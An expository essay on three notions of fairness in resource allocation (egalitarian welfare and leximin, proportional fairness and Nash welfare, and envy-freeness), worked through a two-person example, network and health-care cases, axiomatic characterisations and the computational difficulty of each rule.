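# Three notions of fairness in market mechanisms: egalitarian welfare, proportional fairness and envy-freeness

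## The allocation problem a regulator faces

Fair division is the study of how to split goods among people who value them differently. Economists, mathematicians and computer scientists work on it, and it applies to problems such as dividing inheritances, divorce settlements, computing time and network capacity. The modern theory began during the Second World War with work by the Polish mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus, Bronisław Knaster and Stefan Banach. MacTutor's *Knaster*, a page in the history of mathematics archive at St Andrews, illustrates the difficulty with the example of an inheritance. Three children who inherit money can each take a third, but they can't cut the family home in three, so they need another way to settle who gets what.

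Whenever regulators write the rules of a market or allocate something scarce, the people affected will want the rules to be fair, but "fair" has at least three precise meanings here. *Egalitarian welfare* measures how well off the worst-off participant is, and the egalitarian rule maximizes it. An allocation satisfies *proportional fairness* when no feasible change would make the participants' percentage gains and losses add up to more than zero. It satisfies *envy-freeness* when no participant prefers another's share to their own.

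### Participants, goods and mechanisms

Plaut (2021), in *Algorithms for Fair Public and Private Resource Allocation*, sets out the usual model. It has a fixed list of participants, mostly called agents in the literature, and a fixed list of goods, each with a given supply. Each participant has a utility function, which assigns a number to whatever he or she might receive, with higher numbers for what he or she likes more. An allocation divides the goods among the participants. It is feasible if the total amount received of each good is no more than its supply.

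The model assumes that people care only about their own bundle, meaning the goods they receive. That is reasonable for food or cars, but not for a communal swimming pool, where one decision applies to everybody. Mishra, Padala and Gujar (2023), in *Fair Allocation of Goods and Chores*, give the example of two housemates who have to buy one refrigerator but like different brands. One of them may well be disappointed, but neither can envy the other, because both get the same refrigerator.

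A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports or bids into an allocation. Some mechanisms involve no money. In cut-and-choose, for example, one person cuts a pizza into two parts that she values equally, and the other takes whichever part he prefers. Other mechanisms use prices, and Plaut distinguishes two models of these. In one, people spend real money and care about what they have left. In the other, each person has a fixed budget with no use outside the mechanism. The organiser can even hand out equal budgets of "fake money", so that people can express what they want without the rich outbidding the poor.

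The regulator chooses the rule. Plaut's "social planner" controls all the goods at the outset and so acts as the only seller, but the participants then pursue their own interests under that rule. The choice of rule can greatly affect who gets the goods. Plaut describes three people who want the same supply of water, each with a constant value per unit. With a single price per unit for everyone, the market settles at a price of 6, the most any of them will pay. The person with that value buys all the water and the other two get none. A regulator who finds this unacceptable can change the pricing rule. Many countries charge a price per unit of water that rises with the amount bought, so that more people have access to it.

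### Divisible goods and additive values

A good is divisible if people can split it in any proportion, like a loaf of bread, and indivisible if it has to go to one person whole, like a car. The distinction matters because splitting is the easiest way to be fair. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) notes that no rule can guarantee envy-freeness with indivisible goods. If two people want the only car, for example, the one who doesn't get it will envy the other.

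A lottery helps to some extent. *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation* (Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1973) treats two thirds of an indivisible good as a two-thirds chance of winning it, so the arithmetic for divisible goods still applies. The division is then fair before the draw, but one person still ends up without the car.

Most of the theory also assumes additive utilities, meaning that the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. This is often false. Hsu (2025), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, points out that dog food is useful to someone who has a dog but wastes storage space for someone who has only a cat, so its value depends on what else is in the bundle. Theorists assume additivity anyway largely for practical reasons. Mishra and colleagues observe that a person who had to value every possible bundle of 30 items would have to report more than a billion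 numbers. With additive utilities, the person would report only 30.

A further simplification for divisible goods is to assume that half of a good is worth half as much as the whole. *Fair Allocation of Divisible Goods under Non-Linear Valuations* (Aziz, He and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens without this assumption. In one example, a community group wants a hall for a dinner. Less than half the hall is useless to the group, and anything between half and the whole is no better than half.

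### An example with two people

Suppose Ann and Ben share two divisible goods, X and Y. Their utilities are additive, and a fraction of a good is worth that fraction of its full value.

| | Value of X | Value of Y | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Ben | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If Ann and Ben each get half of X and half of Y, each has a utility of 50. Both are better off if Ann then trades a tenth of X for Ben's half of Y. Ann loses 6 and gains 20, which leaves her with 64, while Ben loses 5 and gains 9, which leaves him with 54.

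An allocation is Pareto optimal if nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. Weinstein and Zeckhauser describe how to find all such allocations between two people. Their method ranks the goods by the ratio of one person's value to the other's, here Ann's to Ben's, and sets a cut-off. Ann gets the goods above the cut-off, Ben gets the goods below it, and the two may split a good that lies exactly on it. Ann's value for X is two thirds of Ben's (60/90) and her value for Y is four times his (40/10), so she should receive all of Y before she receives any of X. As long as Ann holds some X and Ben holds some Y, a trade like the one above will benefit them both.

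The Pareto-optimal allocations together make up the efficient frontier. On its main stretch Ann has all of Y and a share *t* of X, where *t* lies between 0 and 1, and Ben has the rest of X. Their utilities are:

- Ann: 40 + 60*t*
- Ben: 90(1 − *t*)

As *t* rises from 0 to 1, the pair of utilities moves from (40, 90) to (100, 0), and Ben loses 1.5 points for each point Ann gains. The frontier also has a shorter stretch, from (40, 90) to (0, 100), on which Ben has all of X and part of Y. None of the three fairness notions selects a point where Ann has less than 40, so the main stretch is the relevant one here.

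Pareto optimality is a weak requirement. If Ann takes everything, the allocation is Pareto optimal, because any change would hurt her. To choose among the points on the frontier a regulator needs some further standard, and the standard that economists usually associate with efficiency is utilitarian welfare, the sum of all participants' utilities. On the main stretch the sum is

(40 + 60*t*) + 90(1 − *t*) = 130 − 30*t*,

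which is largest at *t* = 0. On the shorter stretch the sum is below 130 everywhere except at that same point. So the utilitarian optimum gives Y to Ann and X to Ben, with utilities of 40 and 90. With additive utilities there is a quicker way to see this: each good goes to whoever values it most. Ann does rather badly out of it, and all three fairness notions would give her some of X, though they differ on how much.

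### Comparing utilities within one person and between people

That result depends on taking the numbers in the table at face value. We can say that Ann values X one and a half times as much as Y by comparing her own utilities, but to say that Ben values X more than Ann does, we have to compare utilities between people.

Doubling both of Ann's values, to 120 for X and 80 for Y, does not change her preferences. She still values X one and a half times as much as Y, and she would accept and refuse the same trades. The Pareto-optimal allocations also stay the same, because both ratios double and Y still comes first. But the utilitarian optimum now gives both goods to Ann.

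The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes two kinds of comparison between people. Utilitarian welfare requires unit comparisons, which set one person's gain against another's. The egalitarian rule requires level comparisons, which concern who is better off overall. Levels can change without affecting unit comparisons. If Ann already had 60 points of utility from some other source, the utilitarian optimum would not change, because moving X around would produce the same gains and losses. But Ann would then have 100 points and Ben 90, so Ben would be the worst-off person. Envy-freeness requires neither comparison, because each person judges all the bundles by their own values.

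Money is one possible common scale. Plaut notes that people who spend real money can express how strongly they want something, while people with a fixed budget can only express which goods they want more than others. But willingness to pay also reflects wealth, so a poor household may bid little for water it badly needs. The example instead assumes that getting everything is worth 100 to each person and getting nothing is worth 0. The encyclopedia entry reports an objection that scales which equate everyone's best and worst outcomes ignore how expensive people's tastes are. A person who is content with cheap food would count as no better off than someone who is satisfied only by caviar, and it isn't obvious that a fair rule should treat them alike. Choosing a scale is therefore an ethical choice, which a regulator makes before adding up utilities or looking for the lowest one.

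### Proportionality and proportional fairness

*Proportionality* is easy to confuse with proportional fairness. It guarantees each of *n* participants a share worth at least 1/*n* of the whole by their own valuation. The idea goes back to Steinhaus, whose 1948 cake-cutting model was, according to Hsu, the first formal model of fair division. For Ann and Ben, proportionality requires a utility of at least 50 each, so the utilitarian optimum is not proportional because it gives Ann only 40.

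With additive utilities, every envy-free allocation that hands out all the goods is also proportional. Hsu proves this by noting that if Ann values her bundle at least as much as each of the *n* bundles, then *n* times her utility is at least the value of all the bundles together, so she has at least 1/*n* of the total. The converse holds for two people but not for three. In Hsu's counterexample, each of three people values their own item at 1, one neighbour's item at 2 and the remaining item at 0. Each person has exactly a third of the total value but envies the neighbour whose item they value at 2.

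An allocation is *proportionally fair* if no feasible change would make the sum of everyone's percentage changes in utility positive. The criterion does not guarantee anyone a fixed share. An early source is *Rate control for communication networks* (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, 1998), a paper about how fast each user of a shared network should be able to send data. In our example, giving Ann a tenth of X at the utilitarian optimum raises her utility from 40 to 46, a gain of 15%, and lowers Ben's from 90 to 81, a loss of 10%. These changes sum to a gain of 5%, so the utilitarian optimum is not proportionally fair.

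The wording used in the literature can make it hard to remember the distinction between proportionality and proportional fairness. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, for instance, explains proportionality by saying that each agent should receive "her proportionally fair share".

### Fairness as an objective or as a constraint

A regulator can build fairness into a rule as an objective, by choosing the feasible allocation that scores highest on some measure of welfare. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, recommend this approach and illustrate it with mortgage lending. The bank's budget and risk tolerance determine which sets of loans are feasible. A welfare function then ranks those sets by how much each applicant would benefit, and can give extra weight to badly off applicants.

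The regulator can instead impose fairness as a constraint, ruling out every allocation that fails the test and pursuing some other goal among those that remain. Weinstein and Zeckhauser give an example with five goods, where the aim is to maximise one person's utility while the other gets at least half of his value for the whole collection. He values the collection at 140, so he must get at least 70, and the first person can then get at most 180. They also mention an objective for the same problem, maximising the smallest fraction of total value that anyone receives.

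The two approaches are formally similar. *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (2024) rewrites a constraint as part of an objective by subtracting an infinite penalty from the value of any outcome that violates it. A finite penalty would allow a large enough gain elsewhere to outweigh some unfairness, which a constraint rules out.

Plaut points out that anyone who knows the participants' utilities can easily check whether an allocation is envy-free, whereas checking that it maximises a welfare function generally requires solving the whole optimisation problem. That is an advantage for a regulator who expects a challenge. But a constraint such as envy-freeness may be impossible to satisfy, as with the single car, or far too easy, since no participant envies another if the regulator keeps all the goods.

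## Theory: egalitarian welfare and the worst-off participant

The egalitarian rule depends on a single number, the utility of the worst-off participant. If *uᵢ*(*A*) is what participant *i* gets from allocation *A*, the rule chooses the feasible *A* with the largest value of

min { *u*₁(*A*), …, *uₙ*(*A*) }.

Engineers usually call the egalitarian rule max-min fairness. On its own the rule can waste resources, because it depends only on the lowest utility. Suppose three people send data over a network with two links, and each person's utility is their data rate. Carla uses only the first link, which has a capacity of 10. Emma uses only the second, which has a capacity of 16, and Dev needs both. Carla and Dev have to share 10 units, so the lowest rate can't exceed 5. Giving everyone a rate of 5 reaches that maximum, but so does giving Carla and Dev 5 each and Emma 11. The two allocations are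 equally good under the egalitarian rule, although the second gives Emma 6 more units without reducing anyone else's rate.

Amartya Sen notes in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* that the plain rule can violate the Pareto principle in this way, but that a refinement he calls leximin does not. Leximin sorts the utilities in each allocation from lowest to highest, then compares two allocations at the first position where the sorted lists differ. The allocation with the higher number there is better. For example, (5, 5, 11) beats (5, 5, 5) at the third position. A change that helps someone and hurts nobody always produces a better list, so a leximin allocation is Pareto optimal.

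*A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) calls this rule "leximax", but *Old and new joint characterizations of leximin and variants of rank-weighted utilitarianism* (Sakamoto, 2024) uses that word for the opposite rule, which favours the best-off person first.

### Rawls's argument and its scope

Many economists trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle allows inequality only to the extent that it benefits the worst-off. In Chen and Hooker's summary of his argument, people negotiate the structure of society in an "original position", before they know their own place in it. Rawls holds that they can rationally accept the risk of ending up at the bottom only if the person at the bottom would have been worse off under any other structure.

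In a similar thought experiment, the economist John Harsanyi asked what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being each member of society. Unlike Rawls, he concluded that this person would maximise average utility, which is the utilitarian rule. Sen points out that Rawls's parties are ignorant in a stronger sense, since they have no probabilities for the places they might occupy. Harsanyi and Rawls therefore disagree largely about whether someone who knows nothing about their future place should treat every place as equally likely.

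As Chen and Hooker note, Rawls also limited his principle in two ways. It governs how a society sets up its institutions, and it covers only "primary goods", such as income and basic rights, which everyone has reason to want. A regulator who maximises the lowest utility in a single market goes beyond both limits. The worst-off bidder in an auction for radio spectrum might be a profitable company, and nothing in the original position suggests that society owes it more spectrum. Rawls's argument therefore gives the egalitarian rule much less support in a single market than the frequent use of his name suggests.

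### Ann and Ben, and the choice of scale

On the main stretch of Ann and Ben's efficient frontier, Ann has all of Y and a share *t* of X. Her utility is 40 + 60*t* and Ben's is 90(1 − *t*). As *t* rises, Ann gains and Ben loses, so the lower of the two utilities is highest where they are equal:

40 + 60*t* = 90(1 − *t*), which gives *t* = 1/3.

Ann gets Y and a third of X, Ben gets the other two thirds of X, and each has a utility of 60. The total is 120, compared with 130 at the utilitarian optimum. The utilities are equal here because Ann's and Ben's utilities trade off against each other along the whole frontier. In the network, Emma gets more than the others because reducing her utility would not help them.

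Now double Ben's reported utilities, to 180 for X and 20 for Y. His preferences have not changed, but the equation has:

40 + 60*t* = 180(1 − *t*), which gives *t* = 7/12.

On the new numbers each person has 75. But Ben now has only five twelfths of X, which is worth 37.5 in the old units, down from 60. He has fallen below the 50 that proportionality would guarantee him, though his preferences haven't changed. Doubling Ann's numbers under the utilitarian rule had the opposite effect, since it gave her both goods. Larger numbers make a person's gains look bigger, which helps them under the utilitarian rule, but also make the person look better off, which hurts them under the egalitarian rule.

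The egalitarian rule depends only on who is worse off, not on how much better off one person is than another. Suppose the choice is between utilities of (60, 60) and (100, 0). The utilitarian rule picks (60, 60), because its sum is 120 rather than 100. If we square every number, the sums become 7,200 and 10,000, and the utilitarian rule picks the other option. The egalitarian rule picks the first option in both cases. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) formalize this property in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. Leximin rankings stay the same under any increasing transformation of utilities, provided it is the same one for everybody.

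Doubling Ben's utilities alone is not a transformation of that kind. D'Aspremont and Gevers recall Arrow's theorem, which implies that, under fairly mild conditions, one person's preferences always prevail if a rule's rankings stay the same under every separate increasing transformation of each person's utilities. The conditions are that there are at least three options and that the rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options by people's utilities for those two alone.

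A regulator can still fix the scale by convention. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a bargaining solution that gives each person the same fraction of the most that person could get, and makes that fraction as large as possible. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, describes it as "a kind of normalised maximin". In the example, Ann could get at most 100 and Ben, with his doubled numbers, at most 200. Ben's fraction is 180(1 − *t*)/200, which equals 90(1 − *t*)/100, so the doubling cancels out and *t* is 1/3 again.

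With divisible goods and additive utilities, the normalised rule also guarantees proportionality. Splitting every good equally among *n* people gives each of them 1/*n* of their maximum utility, and the rule never gives anyone less.

The choice between raw and normalised utilities can change the leximin division considerably. *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting* (2015) compares the two for three people sharing a cake (any divisible good whose parts people value differently). With raw utilities, leximin gives them utilities of 6, 6 and 9. With normalised utilities, it gives each person 5/12 of the value they place on the whole cake.

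### The axioms behind leximin

The economist Peter Hammond isolated the ethical judgement behind leximin in a condition about two people. Suppose everyone else is equally well off under allocations *x* and *y*, and person *i* is worse off than person *j* under both. If *i* prefers *x* and *j* prefers *y*, Hammond equity ranks *x* at least as high as *y*. In symbols, the condition applies whenever

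*yᵢ* < *xᵢ* < *xⱼ* < *yⱼ*.

*On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (2026) compares Hammond equity with the more familiar Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, which applies only if the two people's total utility stays the same. Both conditions favour a move from (40, 90) to (50, 80). Hammond equity also favours a move from (40, 90) to (41, 42), where the worse-off person gains 1 and the other loses 48.

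d'Aspremont and Gevers prove, with an argument they credit to Hammond, that leximin is the only rule that satisfies a strict version of this condition together with three others. The rule must rank one option above another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. It must ignore people's names. And its ranking of two options must depend only on people's utilities for those two.

The condition is about two people, but it has large consequences for bigger groups. Suppose three people have utilities of (1, 100, 100). Strict Hammond equity ranks (1.5, 3, 100) higher, because the first person gains, the second loses but stays ahead of the first, and the third is unaffected. By the same reasoning, (2, 3, 3) is better still. A gain of 1 for the worst-off person therefore outweighs losses of 97 for each of the other two, and adding more steps would extend this to a million others. Hammond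 (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, showed that if individual utilities can take any values and the ranking of two options depends on those options alone, an equity principle for conflicts between two people carries over to the whole society. Sen finds leximin most persuasive for two people, and thinks its least acceptable feature appears when it is extended from two people to many.

D'Aspremont and Gevers derive leximin without assuming Hammond equity. They suppose that the planner can compare levels of utility between people but not gains. They keep the same three conditions and add that people who are indifferent between all the options should not influence the choice. These assumptions imply that either the worse-off person wins every conflict of Hammond's kind or the better-off person does. Excluding the rule that always favours the best-off leaves only leximin.

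This is a reasonable defence of leximin where we can compare only levels of utility. Sen observes that without some measure of gains and losses, it is meaningless to complain that a tiny gain has outweighed a huge loss. But a regulator who measures utility in money or minutes of delay has such a measure, and has to answer the complaint.

Sakamoto names two drawbacks of leximin: it ignores overall losses of welfare, and it is not continuous. Discontinuity is a practical problem when utilities are estimates. Leximin ranks (10.001, 11) above (10, 90), but if the 10.001 were really 10, the ranking would reverse. A measurement error of a thousandth of a point could therefore leave somebody 79 points worse off.

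### People who are expensive to help

The egalitarian rule favours people who are badly off, whether through bad luck or their own choices. Sen notes that it shares this disregard for desert with utilitarianism. It also favours people who are bad at turning resources into utility. If two farms share a water supply and one loses half its water through leaking pipes, a rule that equalises their harvests will send more water to the farm with the leaks.

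Chen and Hooker describe the extreme case, in which one person's welfare takes a very large amount of resources to provide, perhaps because of an incurable disease. Suppose a health service has 100 units of resources for ten patients. Nine of them gain 1 point of utility per unit, and the tenth gains only 0.01. An equal division gives the nine 10 points each and the tenth 0.1. The egalitarian rule gives the tenth patient almost 92 of the 100 units, so that everyone has about 0.92 points. Compared with equal division, the other nine each lose more than nine tenths of their utility, and the tenth gains about 0.8 of a point.

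A cap on what any one patient may receive does not help by itself. With a cap of 10 units, the tenth patient can't get above 0.1, so the plain rule is satisfied even if everyone else is also at 0.1 and 89 units go unused. Leximin would distribute the remainder, giving the other nine patients 10 units each. But the cap then determines the allocation, and it has to come from some judgement outside the rule.

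Normalisation gives the same result without a cap. The tenth patient could get at most 1 point and the others at most 100, so an equal fraction for everyone means 10 units each. Chen and Hooker object that this favours people whose welfare is easy to improve. A health service that followed the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule might spend resources on people with colds to bring them to the same fraction of their potential health as patients with kidney failure. They ask why a person's fair share should depend on potential they have by luck.

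Another reply is to limit how much the others must give up. Alan Williams and Richard Cookson proposed two ways to do this in 2000, which Chen and Hooker set out. One uses the egalitarian rule until it lowers total utility too much, then switches to the utilitarian rule. For two people and a threshold Δ, welfare is the sum of the utilities when they differ by at least Δ, and otherwise twice the lower utility plus Δ. For Ann and Ben, the utilitarian optimum scores 130 if Δ is no more than 50, and the egalitarian allocation scores 120 + Δ. The egalitarian allocation therefore scores higher once Δ exceeds 10, the difference in total utility between the two allocations.

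This can be harsh on a person who needs a lot of resources to benefit. If the tenth patient shared the 100 units with just one of the others, the tenth patient would get nothing under any threshold below about 98.

Williams and Cookson's other proposal starts from the utilitarian rule and switches to the egalitarian one when inequality becomes too great. If the regulator tolerates a gap of 20 points, Ann gets a fifth of X and the utilities are 52 and 72. Chen and Hooker consider Δ's practical meaning an advantage of both methods, because it makes Δ easier to discuss than an abstract parameter.

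The regulator can also give lower utilities more weight without giving them absolute priority. In one of Sakamoto's examples, the lowest of four utilities has a weight of 0.7 and each of the others has a weight of 0.1. With these weights, (10, 20, 90, 100) scores 28 and (8, 30, 90, 100) scores 27.6, so the option that is better for the worst-off person wins despite its smaller total. If the last two people had 1 and 0 instead of 90 and 100, the second option would win by 3.9 to 3.1. This seems sensible, since the first person would no longer be the worst off, but it means that the result can depend on the utilities of people whom the choice does not affect.

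The weights are hard to choose. For Ann and Ben, a weight above 0.6 on the lower utility, with the rest on the higher one, gives the egalitarian allocation, and a weight below 0.6 gives the utilitarian one. Chen and Hooker see no clear way to decide how much extra weight is appropriate, and they raise the same concern about alpha-fairness, in which the weight depends on the size of each utility. Still, a finite weight limits how much can go to one person. Moving a unit to the tenth patient would be worthwhile only if that patient's utility counted more than a hundred times as much as anyone else's.

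### Computing an egalitarian allocation

For divisible resources such as network capacity, the standard method is progressive filling. It starts with everyone at zero and raises all the rates together until some link is full. The rates of that link's users then stop rising, and the rest continue. In the network with Carla, Dev and Emma, all three rates rise to 5, when the first link is full and Carla's and Dev's rates stop. Emma's rate continues to 11, when the second link is full. The result is the leximin allocation.

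Ann and Ben value the goods differently, so raising their quantities together would not equalise their utilities. Their problem is instead a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. The program maximises a number *w* while keeping everyone's utility at or above *w*. For leximin, the regulator fixes the lowest utility at its maximum, solves again for the next lowest, and so on. *Coordinating Charitable Donations with Leontief Preferences* (2023) notes that one program per participant is enough when the constraints are linear.

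Indivisible goods make the problem much harder. Even with only two people who value every item identically, finding the best allocation means splitting a list of numbers into two groups whose totals are as equal as possible. This is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. They call the general task the Santa Claus problem, because Santa has to hand out presents so that the least happy child is as happy as possible.

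One can settle for an approximation. An algorithm with a factor of 4, for instance, guarantees the worst-off person at least a quarter of the best possible minimum. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations*, report that achieving any constant factor better than 2 is NP-hard, even with additive utilities. Their own algorithm's factor grows with the square root of the number of participants, so with 100 participants it is 10 times some constant, which is a weak guarantee. An older method gives a better guarantee when the number of items is not too large, though it becomes slower as its guarantee improves.

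The prospects are better if each item has one fixed value and people differ only in which items they want. *Integrality Gap of 3.4 for Santa Claus* (Boehmer and Huang, 2026) lists a fast algorithm for this case that gets within a factor of 4 of the best possible minimum. It also proves that a linear program, which lets people hold fractions of bundles, overestimates that minimum by a factor of at most 3.4. But the proof does not provide a fast way to find an allocation that good. A regulator could therefore estimate how much the worst-off participant could have without knowing how to achieve it.

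These guarantees cover the worst cases, and real cases are often easier. Chen and Hooker formulate such problems for highly developed integer-programming software. They report that Hooker and Williams successfully tested a threshold model on a health-care problem of realistic size. If the software runs out of time, it generally still returns the best allocation found and an upper bound on the optimum, so the regulator can see how much better the worst-off participant might have done.

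## Theory: proportional fairness and percentage gains

Under the egalitarian rule, a tiny gain for the worst-off person can outweigh a huge loss for everyone else. Proportional fairness limits this by comparing each gain or loss with what the person already has. If Ann goes from 40 to 46 points, she gains 15%, while the same 6 points would be a gain of less than 7% for someone who started with 90.

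Let *xᵢ* be what participant *i* gets from the allocation under test, and suppose that everyone gets something. The allocation is proportionally fair if every feasible alternative, with utilities *yᵢ*, satisfies

(*y*₁ − *x*₁)/*x*₁ + … + (*yₙ* − *xₙ*)/*xₙ* ≤ 0.

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, a paper on how much fair rules reduce efficiency, traces the first use of proportional fairness in telecommunications to 1991 and its name to Kelly and colleagues in 1998.

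Adding 1 to each of the *n* terms turns the condition into

*y*₁/*x*₁ + … + *yₙ*/*xₙ* ≤ *n*.

This version of the definition implies a minimum share. No single term can exceed *n*, so each person gets at least 1/*n* of the most they could get under any feasible allocation. When people divide goods and any one of them could receive everything, a proportionally fair allocation therefore also satisfies proportionality.

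### From percentages to a product

The definition compares one allocation with all the others, but it does not rank the allocations. Suppose two sisters inherit a house and a car. Each values the house at 2 and the car at 1, and each must get one of the two. Swapping would double the utility of the sister with the car and halve the other's, so the percentage changes would sum to +50%. Swapping back would give the same sum, so neither division is proportionally fair.

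This can't happen if the set of feasible utilities is convex, which means that any mixture of two feasible outcomes is also feasible. Splitting the goods or using a lottery can make the set convex. If the sisters toss a coin for the house, each has an expected utility of 1.5. Changing the odds would lower one sister's expected utility by as much as it raised the other's, and since both start from 1.5, their percentage changes would sum to zero.

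On a convex set, an allocation is proportionally fair exactly when it maximises the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities. One half of the proof uses the fact that ln *z* is never more than *z* − 1. Setting *z* = *yᵢ*/*xᵢ* gives

ln *yᵢ* − ln *xᵢ* ≤ (*yᵢ* − *xᵢ*)/*xᵢ*.

If we add this up over everyone, the change in the sum of logarithms is at most the sum of the percentage changes. When we move from a proportionally fair allocation to any alternative, the sum of the percentage changes is never positive, so no alternative has a higher sum of logarithms.

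For the other half, suppose an allocation maximises the sum of logarithms but some alternative has percentage changes that add up to +5%. Because the set is convex, we can move a thousandth of the way there, which produces a thousandth of each percentage change. For small enough steps, the change in a logarithm is almost exactly the proportional change in the number itself, so the sum of logarithms would rise. This contradicts the assumption that it was at its maximum. Le Boudec (2021), in *Rate adaptation, Congestion Control and Fairness*, proves the equivalence for data networks and shows that they have exactly one proportionally fair allocation.

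The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so the rule also maximises the product of utilities. Economists call this product Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash. Viswanathan (2026) defines it instead as the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product, which ranks allocations the same way. If anyone gets nothing, the product is zero, so the rule gives everyone something whenever possible. But if two people want one car and a lottery is not allowed, the product is zero whoever gets it, so the rule doesn't determine who should.

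Maximising the product is computationally hard for indivisible goods, though the maximum is easier to approximate than the egalitarian optimum. For additive utilities, Viswanathan reports that an earlier algorithm guarantees about 69% of the best geometric mean. Viswanathan improves this guarantee by a small constant, but guaranteeing more than about 94% is NP-hard.

### Ann and Ben

On the main stretch of the efficient frontier, the product of Ann's and Ben's utilities is

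(40 + 60*t*) × 90(1 − *t*).

It is largest where a small increase in *t* would raise Ann's utility by the same percentage as it lowered Ben's:

60/(40 + 60*t*) = 90/(90(1 − *t*)), which gives *t* = 1/6.

| Rule | Ann's share of X | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 40 | 90 | 130 | 3,600 |
| Proportionally fair | 1/6 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 3,750 |
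| Egalitarian | 1/3 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 3,600 |

If we move from the egalitarian allocation to the proportionally fair one, Ann loses 16.7% and Ben gains 25%. If we start from the utilitarian allocation instead, Ann gains 25% and Ben loses 16.7%. The percentage changes have a positive sum in both moves, so neither starting point is proportionally fair. Moving from the proportionally fair allocation, (50, 75), to either of the other two would give one person a 20% gain and the other a 20% loss, which sum to zero.

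If Ben's utilities double, to 180 for X and 20 for Y, the product doubles at every value of *t*, so it is still largest at *t* = 1/6. Ben still gets five sixths of X, though his utility is 150 instead of 75. Under the egalitarian rule, he lost a good deal of X when his utilities doubled.

Adding a constant to someone's utility does make a difference. Suppose Ann has 60 points from some other source and the regulator counts them. Her utility is then 100 before she gets any X, so each extra piece is a smaller percentage gain, and the rule gives her none. A regulator who uses proportional fairness can therefore avoid choosing a common scale, but still has to decide what counts as zero utility. For example, how much new radio spectrum a telephone company gets may depend heavily on whether the regulator counts the spectrum it already holds.

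### Nash's axioms as claims about fairness

The product of gains first appeared in a theory of bargaining. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational people could each expect from a deal that required both to consent. He set each person's utility from failing to agree at zero and allowed lotteries, which makes the feasible set convex. He then proved that only one rule satisfies four conditions, and that this rule maximises the product of the two people's gains.

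To prove this for Ann and Ben, we divide her utilities by 50 and his by 75, so that the proportionally fair allocation becomes (1, 1). By the inequality above, no feasible pair now adds up to more than 2. The larger set of all pairs that add up to at most 2 is symmetric between the two people, so a symmetric rule that wastes nothing must choose (1, 1) from it. Since (1, 1) is also in the smaller feasible set, Nash's independence condition requires the rule to choose it there too. By scale invariance, the rule must then choose 50 for Ann and 75 for Ben in the original units.

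Massoulié (2007), in *Structural Properties of Proportional Fairness*, notes that proportional fairness is the only allocation rule that satisfies the same four conditions for any number of network users, if each user's utility is a linear function of their data rate.

Nash meant to describe what bargainers would do. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that a bargaining rule can also serve as a recommendation, like an arbitrator's. A condition that is plausible as a description may be less plausible as a recommendation, so a regulator has to reconsider each condition.

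**Pareto optimality** excludes waste. It is hard to object to, but it contributes little to fairness, since giving Ann everything would satisfy it.

**Symmetry** requires equal utilities whenever swapping the two people would leave the set of feasible utilities unchanged. Nash justified it by assuming equal bargaining skill. *Stability, Fairness and random walks* (2017) treats it as a natural requirement of fairness. I agree up to a point, but the model contains only utilities. If one of the two sisters had spent ten years caring for their parents, the rule would not account for that. Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to this restriction, known as welfarism. The restriction applies equally to the egalitarian and utilitarian rules in that survey.

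**Scale invariance** requires that multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number not change who gets what. This is reasonable if the numbers only represent preferences, as in Ann's and Ben's case. But *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* points out that utilities sometimes have real units, such as money, hours of delay or years of life adjusted for health. In the earlier health service, where nine patients gain 1 point per unit and the tenth gains 0.01, proportional fairness ignores the factor of 0.01 and gives all ten patients 10 units. If the points are years of healthy life, nine people get ten years each and the tenth gets about five weeks. An egalitarian would object that the tenth patient is far worse off than the others, and a utilitarian that the tenth patient's units would do a hundred times as much good elsewhere.

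Under scale invariance, multiplying a utility function by a positive constant doesn't change the outcome, but changing the function's shape can. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff *t* between 0 and 1. The Union's utility is 1 − *t* and the candidate's is *t*, so the product of their utilities is largest at a tariff of 1/2. If the candidate's utility is √*t* instead, it still prefers higher tariffs but is more averse to risk, and the tariff falls to 1/3. A cautious negotiator may well settle for less, but it's much less clear why an arbitrator should award them less.

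**Independence of irrelevant alternatives** is the most controversial condition. If a rule chooses an outcome and other options are then removed, it must still choose that outcome. Nash argued that two people who consider a bargain fair should be willing to agree in advance not to consider some of the other possible bargains.

Suppose Finn and Grace can reach any pair of utilities that adds up to at most 100. The rule gives them 50 each. If a regulation caps Grace's utility at 50, the rule still gives them 50 each, although Grace now gets her maximum and Finn gets only half of his. Nakamura (2025) describes this as the long-standing criticism that the rule can't respond when the loss of options shifts bargaining power. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives everyone the same fraction of their maximum, would give Finn about 67 and Grace about 33.

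This objection is weaker as a point about fairness than it looks. Grace has lost only outcomes that were better for her than an equal split. A fair arbitrator would not have chosen those anyway, so it is odd that losing them should reduce her utility by a third.

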